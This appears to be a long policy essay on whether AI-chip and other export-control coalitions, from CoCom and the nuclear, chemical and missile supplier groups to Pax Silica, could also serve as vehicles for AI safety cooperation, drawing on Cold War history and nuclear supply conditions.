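# Can coalitions that restrict AI technology also serve as vehicles for safety cooperation?

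## Technology-control coalitions and how to tell a safety norm from a denial rule

A technology-control coalition is a group of states that agree to restrict the supply of goods or knowledge to others. The United States has coordinated such restrictions with its allies since 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Export Controls—International Coordination*. The early agreements covered military and industrial equipment, and later ones covered nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, where several leading makers of these machines are based, tightened their own export rules in 2023. In December 2025, seven governments launched Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, and many more have since signed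 its declaration.

Governments in these coalitions also have reason to worry about AI systems that fail, fall into the wrong hands or escape human control. Safety cooperation means working together to reduce those dangers, for example through common tests, incident warnings and shared methods. A coalition that already restricts AI technology seems convenient for this work, because its members know one another, their officials meet, and together they control goods that outsiders want. But its restrictions target a rival state, and an accident in that state's laboratories could harm everyone. Whether one coalition can both restrict technology and support safety cooperation depends on what its rules are for and whom they bind.

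### Export controls and why suppliers coordinate them

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. States in a coalition agree on a common control list, and each then writes it into its own law. In Britain, a product needs a licence if it appears on the national military list or on a list of dual-use items, and the UK government takes the dual-use entries from the international regimes. BIS's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, a page from the export-control bureau of the US Department of Commerce, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. A standard example is a precision machine tool that can cut parts for a car engine or a uranium centrifuge.

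Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of states that export nuclear goods, use judgement in deciding which dual-use items to add to their control list. They ask whether weapons programmes have sought the item, whether it can be controlled, and whether controlling it would do any good. In answering, they consider the number of possible suppliers and the volume of legitimate trade. Since every list has gaps, members also require a licence for unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for a nuclear explosive.

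One supplier's refusal to sell achieves little if another supplier sells instead. The buyer still gets the machine, the firm that obeyed its government loses the order, and that government loses any influence the sale might have given it over how the machine is used. Congress wrote part of this reasoning into the U.S. Code, where it states that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export controls at the end of the Cold War, describes a 1988 amendment that went further and barred unilateral national-security controls on anything foreigners could also supply.

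The Australia Group was formed to align national controls on chemicals that can be used to make weapons. In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries put controls on such chemicals, but they differed between countries, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to work on aligning the rules.

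Some coalitions add a no-undercut rule, a promise to consult another member before selling something that member has refused to sell. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have made that promise. The rule is weaker than its name suggests. The second supplier may still sell after consulting, since each government makes the final decision on its own licences.

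### The coalitions

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts four of the coalitions in the table as supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting states with common guidelines. They are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Cold War embargo body that had 17 members when it closed. The count of Pax Silica signatories comes from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The last row is a network of government institutes that test AI models, and it restricts no trade. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*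 dates the network to November 2024.

| Coalition | Dates | Members | Target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 at its end | Soviet bloc and China | Keep strategic technology from Cold War rivals |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | 48 states | Any buyer that might turn nuclear goods to weapons | Keep civil nuclear trade out of weapons programmes |
| Australia Group | Since 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Any would-be maker of chemical or biological weapons | Align national licensing rules |
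| MTCR | Since 1987 | 35 states | Any buyer seeking missiles for weapons of mass destruction | Limit the spread of such missiles |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 states | No named state | Prevent destabilising build-ups of arms |
| Allied chip controls | Since 2022 | United States, Japan, Netherlands, each under its own law | Chiefly China | Limit access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
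| Pax Silica | Since December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Dependence on vulnerable supply chains | Secure the inputs to AI |
| AI testing network | Since November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | None | Develop shared methods for testing advanced AI |

Pax Silica and the testing network overlap more in membership than in purpose. Six of Pax Silica's seven founders (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the network; Israel is the exception. The European Union, another network member, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The shared members could therefore run their restrictions and their safety work through one body or two.

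For AI, the relevant items are chips, model weights and model evaluations. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes large, visible data centres full of chips from a very narrow supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list. Weights are the numbers that training produces, so a thief who copies them has the model without the cost of training it. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and they make up much of the knowledge that safety cooperation would have to share. Belfield's case for governing AI through chips assumes that computing power will keep driving progress, and Belfield grants that better algorithms,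 or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

### Three aims behind the same licence

A government that refuses a licence may have any of three aims. The first is denial, which means withholding technology from a named rival to keep that rival weaker, however it uses the technology. The second is non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to anyone new, friend or rival. The third is safer use, which a government pursues by setting a condition of supply, a safety or security requirement that the buyer must meet before the sale goes ahead.

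A denial rule keeps technology from a country because it is a rival. Under such a rule, nuclear suppliers would refuse to sell a rival a power reactor even if it offered to open every building to inspectors, but would sell one to an ally with a poorer record.

Suppose instead that the suppliers stop exporting this type of reactor to anyone, including allies and one another. It no longer matters who the buyer is or how careful it would be, and even countries that only want electricity can't buy the reactor from them. Rules this strict are rare. The only absolute prohibition in the MTCR's guidelines is a ban on exporting factories for rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres.

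Nuclear suppliers mostly sell reactors on the condition that the buyer accepts inspections. The buyer must also promise peaceful use, guard the plant and ask before passing anything on to another country. Unless it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it must have a full-scope safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear activities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains that NSG members should forgo nuclear trade with governments that refuse such inspections. Suppliers can therefore still refuse a sale, but the buyer can lift the refusal by changing its own conduct. According to the NSG, almost all refusals by its members have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

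Even this arrangement covers less than the word "safety" suggests. The inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted to a weapons programme, but preventing a meltdown is not their job. A condition on the sale of AI chips could have the same gap, since it might require guards, locks and an inventory at the data centre without addressing how safely the models produced there behave.

Real rules often combine denial with non-proliferation. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls provides for restricting items that would add significantly to any country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and that wording suits both aims equally well. Similarly, ten Pax Silica governments undertook in November 2026 to protect technologies whose theft or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military advantage, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8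 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). That protection could mean tighter security or a longer embargo.

The control list doesn't settle whether a rule is a safety norm or a denial rule either. CoCom drew up its lists for an embargo on the Soviet bloc. When it ended on 31 March 1994, its members kept using those lists as a basis for worldwide controls until they had a successor ready. The items stayed much the same, but the declared aim changed. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, "is not directed against any state or group of states".

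The choice of tool depends on the aim. The 1991 National Academies panel thought that controls suited to slowing improvements in Soviet weapons might be ineffective and unreasonably burdensome against the spread of chemical weapons, which involved many more countries and simpler, more widely available technology. Officials who pursue one aim also have less time for others. Governments increasingly use export controls as what SIPRI calls "offensive economic tools", and SIPRI sees a risk that this will draw resources and political attention away from non-proliferation.

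Defenders of denial can argue that withholding chips from a careless rival keeps a dangerous technology in fewer hands and gives the leading states time to make their own systems safe. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the leading states use the time that way, and a denial rule does not require them to. A safety norm would, because it is a shared rule about handling a dangerous technology that also binds the states that made the rule.

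### Four tests for a coalition

Four questions help establish whether a coalition is a vehicle for safety cooperation. Do its rules bind the members' own conduct? Do members exchange safety knowledge? Does anyone check compliance? Can a rival join by meeting stated standards? For a pure denial arrangement, the answer to all four would be no. Most actual coalitions fall somewhere in between, and the answers are usually matters of degree.

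A rule can restrict what a member sells without restricting what it does itself. The MTCR guidelines apply to exports to members as well as outsiders, and membership gives no right to anyone else's technology, but the regime does not limit the missiles that members build for themselves. Nuclear suppliers, most of which are major importers, also accept duties as buyers, but the requirement for full-scope safeguards covers only states without nuclear weapons, so several of the largest suppliers are exempt. The Australia Group comes closest to a norm that binds members' own conduct, though that norm comes from treaties outside the group. *The Australia Group at 40*, an article in the Australian public-policy journal Pearls and Irritations, points out that all the group's members belong to the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. An equivalent for AI would require members to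 test their own frontier models and protect their own weights, whatever they decided about sales to China. A coalition without such a rule may still do some good, but its rival has grounds for seeing the coalition's talk of safety as a pretext for denial.

Technology-control coalitions exchange plenty of information, most of it about trade. Wassenaar Arrangement members report every six months on arms transfers to non-members, and on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods. These reports help a licensing officer spot a buyer who is trying several countries, but they don't help an engineer run a dangerous technology without accidents. The AI testing network shares technical knowledge that such an engineer could use. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first joint guidance,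 which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out the most that a model can do. But even allies withhold some information. Canada's institute, writing on one of the network's themes, argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but for withholding sensitive data on biological or cyber hazards, along with insights into how attackers get past a model's safeguards.

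The supplier regimes have weak compliance mechanisms by design. The MTCR has no verification provisions, and members raise doubts about one another bilaterally. Participants in the Australia Group take on no legally binding obligations, so the group depends on shared commitment and the strength of each country's own measures. In nuclear trade, IAEA inspectors visit the buyer's plants to check that it is keeping its promises, but they do not review the seller's licensing decisions. A safety norm for AI would need someone to check that the states that wrote it are following it.

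A rival's chance of joining a regime depends on both the written criteria and who applies them. The Australia Group asks candidates for proven compliance with the chemical and biological weapons conventions and an effective system of export controls and enforcement, but it admits members only by consensus, so a single government can keep out a state that meets every criterion. A state can avoid this obstacle by adhering to a regime, which means following its guidelines without membership or a vote. To adhere to the nuclear guidelines, a government writes to the head of the IAEA that it will follow them, and it needs no one's approval.

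Rivals have also joined as full members. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China joined the nuclear group in 2004. All three bodies decide by consensus, so any member can block a rival's admission, but a rival that is admitted can then veto decisions. SIPRI reported in 2026 that the war between Russia and Ukraine was still affecting the work of all four supplier regimes.

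## CoCom: a common embargo list among allies, 1949–1994

CoCom's fundamental objective, according to the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987), was to deny the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies the latest Western technology, or at least delay their access to it, so that they could not close the gap in military systems. Its members did not set out to make any technology safer, but they had to agree on technical definitions, meet every week and rely on one another's officials. A coalition that wanted to cooperate on safety would have to do much the same.

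### From control list to export licence

The United States, Britain and France worked out the idea of a common embargo list in private talks after the Second World War, and by 1948 Washington was recruiting other West European governments. CoCom opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) gives the fullest public account of its secret procedure. The Office, a research arm of Congress, doubted that a written founding agreement had ever existed. Members had a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty obligation, to follow the licensing rules they had all accepted. Secrecy also spared them a debate at home, and West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

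The committee kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines, and it had three levels of control. Items on the first level were embargoed, and a member could sell them to the Soviet bloc only if the others granted an exception. Members could sell items on the second level up to a fixed quantity. They could sell items on the third level freely if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

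The members reviewed the lists every few years. A government that wanted to add or remove an item submitted a proposal at least four months before the review, and others could respond with counterproposals. The delegates then negotiated a common text in two rounds. In Washington, technical groups prepared the American position by asking who else made the item and whether Soviet engineers could reverse-engineer the technology.

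Every member had to agree to every change to the embargo list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) called this sensible for additions, since all members had to be convinced that a new control was wise. The rule did harm when applied to removals, because one government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control. The others might then support the control in name but enforce it laxly.

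A French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet factory would apply to the French government, which, if it supported the sale, would ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider such requests and had 18 days to decide, with an automatic extension of two weeks. A single objection blocked the request. France could still approve the sale by declaring a national-interest exception, but one State Department official counted only about a dozen of these in 30 years. Governments with awkward cases far more often kept them out of CoCom, sometimes by settling them directly with other governments.

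Most requests to sell embargoed items succeeded. Members rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases rejected in 1977. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

CoCom, which was based in Paris, could not punish violations. Each member relied on its own licensing officers, customs service and police to enforce the embargo. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a legal study of CoCom's weaknesses, describes the main safeguard for goods traded between Western countries. The importer's government issued a certificate promising that nobody would re-export the goods without its approval, and a second document confirmed that they had arrived. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Before 1976 it had no computer system or military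 advisers.

### Aid, fear and commercial jealousy

American aid gave the early committee much of its leverage. In 1949 the United States sent Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Washington could cut off aid to a country that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did. CoCom's exceptions procedure helped it avoid doing so, because the committee's approval of a sale gave the president grounds to continue the aid. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than American aid, and the threat to cut off aid was becoming less effective.

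Washington also had leverage because European firms that built American components into their products often needed a US licence to re-export them. Countries with controls equivalent to CoCom's could get easier licensing terms. But fear of the Soviet Union probably did more to keep the committee together in later decades. The 1987 panel found no serious challenge in the alliance to the premise that Soviet purchases of leading dual-use technology were a military threat. The embargo also cost its members fairly little, because trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025).

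Commercial rivalry helped CoCom enforce its embargo, but it also made governments suspect one another's motives. German and French officials said that firms watched their competitors for illegal sales. In the 1970s the United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, yet it made about half of all exception requests and was the slowest to answer other members' requests. Some Europeans concluded that Washington was holding up their sales so that American firms could win the orders.

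The 1987 panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. Bureaucracy is a more likely explanation for the delays, since an earlier audit had found that some American export-control officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines. The suspicion still did damage, and a safety body that handled commercially valuable information about its members' products could easily face the same suspicion.

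### China, Poland and the purpose of the embargo

During the Korean War, CoCom members set up a China Committee (ChinCom) to run controls on China and North Korea that were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes these controls as a punitive reaction to China's part in the war. It cites a 1952 CIA memo that called the problem of controls on the China area "significantly different" from that on the rest of the Soviet bloc. The extra restrictions, known as the China differential, ended in 1957, and ChinCom stopped working as a separate body.

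By 1979 West German officials feared that a new differential, this time in China's favour, might break CoCom up. They believed that the committee could survive only if it treated all communist countries alike. It stopped doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when members agreed to allow no exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. In 1985 they also approved faster handling of exception requests for China. The 1987 panel attributed China's easier treatment to its new foreign and economic policies, which had altered the West's view of the risk. CoCom had thus treated China more strictly when its political relations with the West were poor and more leniently when they improved.

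The most bitter dispute came from an attempt to use technology controls as punishment. When Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, then extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, on the grounds that their products used American technology. Lind and Mastanduno recount that Margaret Thatcher, whose country faced layoffs as a result, said "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

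The allies had agreed to restrict goods of military value, but Washington was now asking them to penalise political conduct and proposing to add oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list. Europeans were already wary after a quarrel in 1962, when the United States used NATO to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany forced its companies to cancel contracts, while Britain ignored the ban. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making industry.

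CoCom nevertheless became more active during the dispute of the early 1980s. In January 1982 it held its first high-level meeting in 25 years, and it had held two more by 1985. Members ended a ten-year argument about computers with a compromise that removed less powerful machines from the list, and they added some machine tools, chipmaking equipment and software. So technical cooperation survived a serious political fight, at least while members still feared the same enemy.

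### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began when Moscow learned from the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, that the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then looked for machines that could cut smoother blades. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm, and in 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four large milling machines. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computers and software to run them.

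King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that CoCom's rules barred exports to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, the separate directions in which a machine can move the tool or the workpiece. More axes allow it to cut more complicated curves. Toshiba's machines had nine, but the company told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg described its computers as equipment for two-axis machines, and both governments issued licences. Toshiba later sold four more machines, with five axes each, disguised as drilling equipment.

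Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials credited a letter to CoCom from the trading firm's Moscow manager, who had threatened to expose the sale unless someone paid him. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. In both accounts, the paperwork CoCom required did not reveal the fraud. The public learned of it only in April 1987.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty estimated at $100 million or more. The criminal penalties in Tokyo were light by comparison. *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported a fine of about $15,700 and suspended prison sentences for two executives. Prosecutors could charge them only over later deliveries of parts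 and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired.

The American penalties were narrower than the full White House ban on Toshiba imports that Galeev and Sastry describe. According to the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, the president's order of December 1988 barred federal agencies from buying from four companies, including Toshiba Machine's parent, for three years. It also banned imports for three years, but only of products from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company.

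The harm done by the sale is hard to establish. King's College London found estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet Union had also improved its submarines through its own work, and it had other possible suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. France's lax enforcement had given a Japanese firm a reason to cheat.

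### How well the embargo worked

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, and the evidence for them is uneven. They argue first that controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect. Soviet civilian industry also served the army, so American officials kept finding military uses for ordinary goods. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its focus from finished products to the know-how behind them and listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its allies to tighten restrictions even on personal computers with common commercial uses.

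These examples show constant American pressure for more controls, but not that CoCom's list kept growing. Estimates published by the Office of Technology Assessment show that the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, shrank to 118 by July 1958, and stood at roughly 150 from 1969 to 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover a whole class of machines, but a CIA paper from the early 1980s also described the trend up to 1979 as gradual liberalisation. Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reports that in January 1988, after the Toshiba scandal, members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to shorten the list. Allies could use their vetoes to limit the expansion that Washington wanted.

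The second lesson, that the Soviet Union got much of the technology anyway, has better support. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were trying to acquire it abroad. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Legal sales also contributed, though perhaps less than Lind and Mastanduno suggest. They write of thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, while the Office's figures for 1974 to 1977 range from 836 to 1,646 approvals a year.

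Their third lesson is that controls cause resentment among allies. The pipeline dispute supports this, since it damaged relations among CoCom's members even though they shared an enemy and traded little with it.

Galeev and Sastry view the embargo more favourably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They point out that CoCom regularly coordinated the leading manufacturing powers, and that it already existed when transistors transformed telecommunications in the 1950s, which reinforced the American head start. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research organisation, also calls the controls successful, but adds that Soviet and Chinese isolation from Western trade made them much easier to run. The 1987 panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

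The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom, but the embargo may well have slowed its progress. Lind and Mastanduno themselves cite the economist Philip Hanson, who thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint, and a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon's export-control director that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The later figures on microelectronics also fit this view, because the lead shrank as Soviet agents got round the controls, which suggests that the controls had been protecting it. But the 1978 estimate and the later figures both came from the Pentagon, which argued for strict controls.

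The weakness of the Soviet economy makes the embargo's effect hard to isolate. Installing unfamiliar equipment could cause Soviet factory managers to miss their production quotas. Galeev and Sastry add evidence from Soviet archives that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer. This supports Lind and Mastanduno's view that the Soviet system held the country back more than CoCom did. Galeev and Sastry come close to this view, concluding that CoCom's results were mixed even under nearly ideal conditions.

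A better figure exists for the cost of American controls, though these went well beyond CoCom's. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, Finan's study for the 1987 panel, put the direct cost to the US economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion, along with 188,000 jobs. The $9.3 billion included $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries and $1.4 billion in lost sales to communist countries. Customers in those Western countries were buying elsewhere to avoid American licensing. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the panel's report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

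### What members built besides denial

Over decades of weekly meetings, CoCom's members developed ways of cooperating beyond the embargo list. Their subcommittee on export controls met in Rome for several days in the late 1950s, according to minutes released by the CIA. By the mid-1980s, the subcommittee was comparing the export rules of some 20 countries outside CoCom and setting common aims for talks with them. A separate group of military experts advised on which technologies would help the Soviet armed forces.

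Licensing offices grew too, often after a failure. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences at the time of the Toshiba scandal, while the US Commerce Department had 488 in its licensing office alone. Norway then proposed increasing its licensing staff by about half, and Japan planned to go from 34 inspectors to 80. Japan and the United States also agreed to exchange visits by export-control specialists.

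CoCom's common technical definitions were perhaps the most reusable thing it produced. Officials in Tokyo and Oslo could apply the same limit on a milling machine's axes, and the shared lists outlived the committee. Governments that wanted to test AI models together would also need shared definitions, trained staff and regular meetings. CoCom is evidence that allies can build all of these without a treaty and maintain them through serious quarrels.

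All of this cooperation concerned enforcement. CoCom's experts discussed whether a computer would help the Soviet military, and its licensing officers learned to recognise suspicious buyers. Neither task produced a safety norm or required anyone to learn how to prevent accidents.

CoCom therefore fails the first of the four tests, whether its rules bound the members' own conduct. The rules covered only what members sold to communist countries, so a member was free to build nine-axis machines and use them in its own shipyards to make quieter submarines. CoCom's members also exchanged almost no safety knowledge, which is the second test. The information they shared was about goods, buyers and methods of evasion. American and Soviet specialists who worked on nuclear safety in the same years did so through other channels.

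CoCom does a little better on the third test, whether anyone checked compliance. Members examined one another's exception requests and could partly check where goods had gone by using delivery documents. But each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee, and licensing officers relied on exporters to describe their machines truthfully.

CoCom failed the fourth test. The Soviet Union could not join by meeting a standard, because the embargo existed to restrict it, and Russia entered the successor regime only after the Cold War. CoCom came closest to offering Moscow a condition it could meet when a West German company planned in 1975 to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in the committee that the Soviet Union had never accepted on-site IAEA inspections, which would have been a condition of supply. But Washington also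 had doubts about the security risks of selling the Soviet Union nuclear technology at all, so accepting inspections might not have secured the sale. West Germany abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because of a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin.

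## Nuclear, chemical and missile supplier groups: conditions attached to sales

In 1975, Soviet officials met in London with officials from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Canada, France and Japan to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology to other countries. India had exploded a nuclear device the year before, which showed all seven governments that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The talks grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part as a seller while it was still the main target of CoCom's embargo. The IAEA first published the group's guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), and the governments that wrote in support included the United States, the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany.

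The two blocs could agree on these rules partly because neither was the target. The rules also differed from an embargo. A supplier group starts with a list of dangerous goods, as CoCom did, but it can attach conditions to their sale instead of blocking it. Conditions that enough buyers accept become a standard of conduct.

### The terms of a nuclear sale

The group built on a rule in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty doesn't define that equipment, so fifteen exporting states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) explains that the result is called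 the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

If a country without nuclear weapons wanted to buy a power reactor, the seller would follow the guidelines reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). The seller would start with the trigger list, which covers reactors and their fuel, along with plants for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and making heavy water. An earlier edition, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), excludes test reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year and shipments of less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year.

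A power reactor is on the list, so the buyer's government must formally promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive device. That includes a device meant for a peaceful explosion, which is what India called its 1974 test.

The buyer must also physically protect the reactor and its fuel against unauthorised use, in line with IAEA recommendations. The buyer's government is responsible for this protection but must agree on the level with the supplier. The two must also agree on who is responsible for the material in transit.

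The buyer must also have its full-scope safeguards agreement in force, and the supplier has to plan for the agreement's failure. If the buyer ends the agreement, a new one must cover at least the supplied goods and whatever they produce. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the two governments should agree on another way to verify. A buyer that rejects such an arrangement should let the supplier take the goods back.

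The last condition is that the buyer may pass listed goods to a third country only if that country makes the same promises. The original supplier must also consent to retransfers of weapons-usable material, heavy water, and enrichment or reprocessing technology. It must consent to exports of copies too, such as an enrichment plant that the buyer learned to build from an imported one.

Before 1992, the nuclear suppliers had no joint rule requiring full-scope safeguards, so a buyer could import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected plant nearby, staffed by engineers who had trained on the import. The suppliers did little as a group between 1978 and 1991. In 1990, a committee of the NPT's review conference recommended such a rule, and the suppliers adopted it in Warsaw in 1992. The treaty's parties, most of them buyers, endorsed it in 1995, so a rule that sellers had made among themselves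 gained the support of many of the countries it bound.

The condition does not apply to contracts signed before 3 April 1992 or, for governments that adopted the guidelines later, to contracts signed before they adopted them. Suppliers may also sell to a country without full-scope safeguards when the sale is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia used this exception in 2001 to ship fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although most other members objected. A safety clause in an AI agreement could become a similar loophole if each seller judged for itself what safety required.

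Sales of enrichment plants carry stricter terms because the plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The 2011 revision set six criteria for buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology, one of which is a commitment to IAEA safety standards and international safety conventions. This is one of the few places where the guidelines address accidents as well as theft and weapons. Under the guidelines, sellers of established enrichment technology should also supply it in a form the buyer cannot replicate, but still share what the buyer needs for regulation and safe operation, as long as this does not reveal how to build the machines. The suppliers evidently thought that safety knowledge could be separated from manufacturing knowledge, at least for centrifuges.

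If a buyer breaks its promises, suppliers should consult one another promptly and consider suspending sales in the meantime. When the IAEA's board finds a country in breach of its safeguards obligations, the group should hold a special meeting within a month to decide on a response, though each government still decides whether to stop its own trade.

### The exemption for India

India built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, but it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it first tested after the 1967 cut-off. The 1992 condition therefore barred most nuclear sales to India unless it opened its whole programme to inspectors. In September 2008, three years after the United States and India issued a joint statement, the group agreed by consensus to let members sell to India without requiring this.

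The decision was based on Indian commitments listed in the NPT Briefing Book. India would separate its civil and military nuclear facilities and place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. It would also strengthen its export controls, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members could sell only to the inspected civil facilities and would tell one another which sales they had approved.

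Critics objected that the group had waived its central condition for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India could buy foreign reactors while keeping a military programme closed to inspectors, and imported fuel could free its own uranium for weapons. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in order to trade could reasonably question what they had gained, since India could now trade without giving up its own.

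The suppliers answered that the exemption brought more of India's programme under international rules. They had a point, since sixteen years of refusing to sell to India had not persuaded it to accept full-scope safeguards, and it now had to control its own nuclear exports as members did. But the exemption also showed that a large enough buyer with a powerful sponsor could negotiate a weaker condition. Governments that attach safety conditions to AI chips would face the same pressure from their biggest customers and closest partners.

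### When one member refuses a sale

Conditions also weaken if a buyer can go to another supplier to avoid them. The no-undercut rule is meant to prevent this. In a hypothetical case, a firm in member A applies for a licence to ship a corrosion-resistant reaction vessel to a company, Meridian Fertilisers. The vessel is on the Australia Group's equipment list, and A's officials have evidence that Meridian passes equipment to a chemical weapons programme, so they refuse the licence and notify the other members.

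A month later, Meridian orders a similar vessel from a firm in member B, and B's licensing officer finds A's notice. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the two sales are "essentially identical", because the equipment has similar specifications and the buyer is the same. B must therefore consult A before granting a licence. B might then learn of A's evidence and refuse as well, or decide that A was mistaken and approve the sale.

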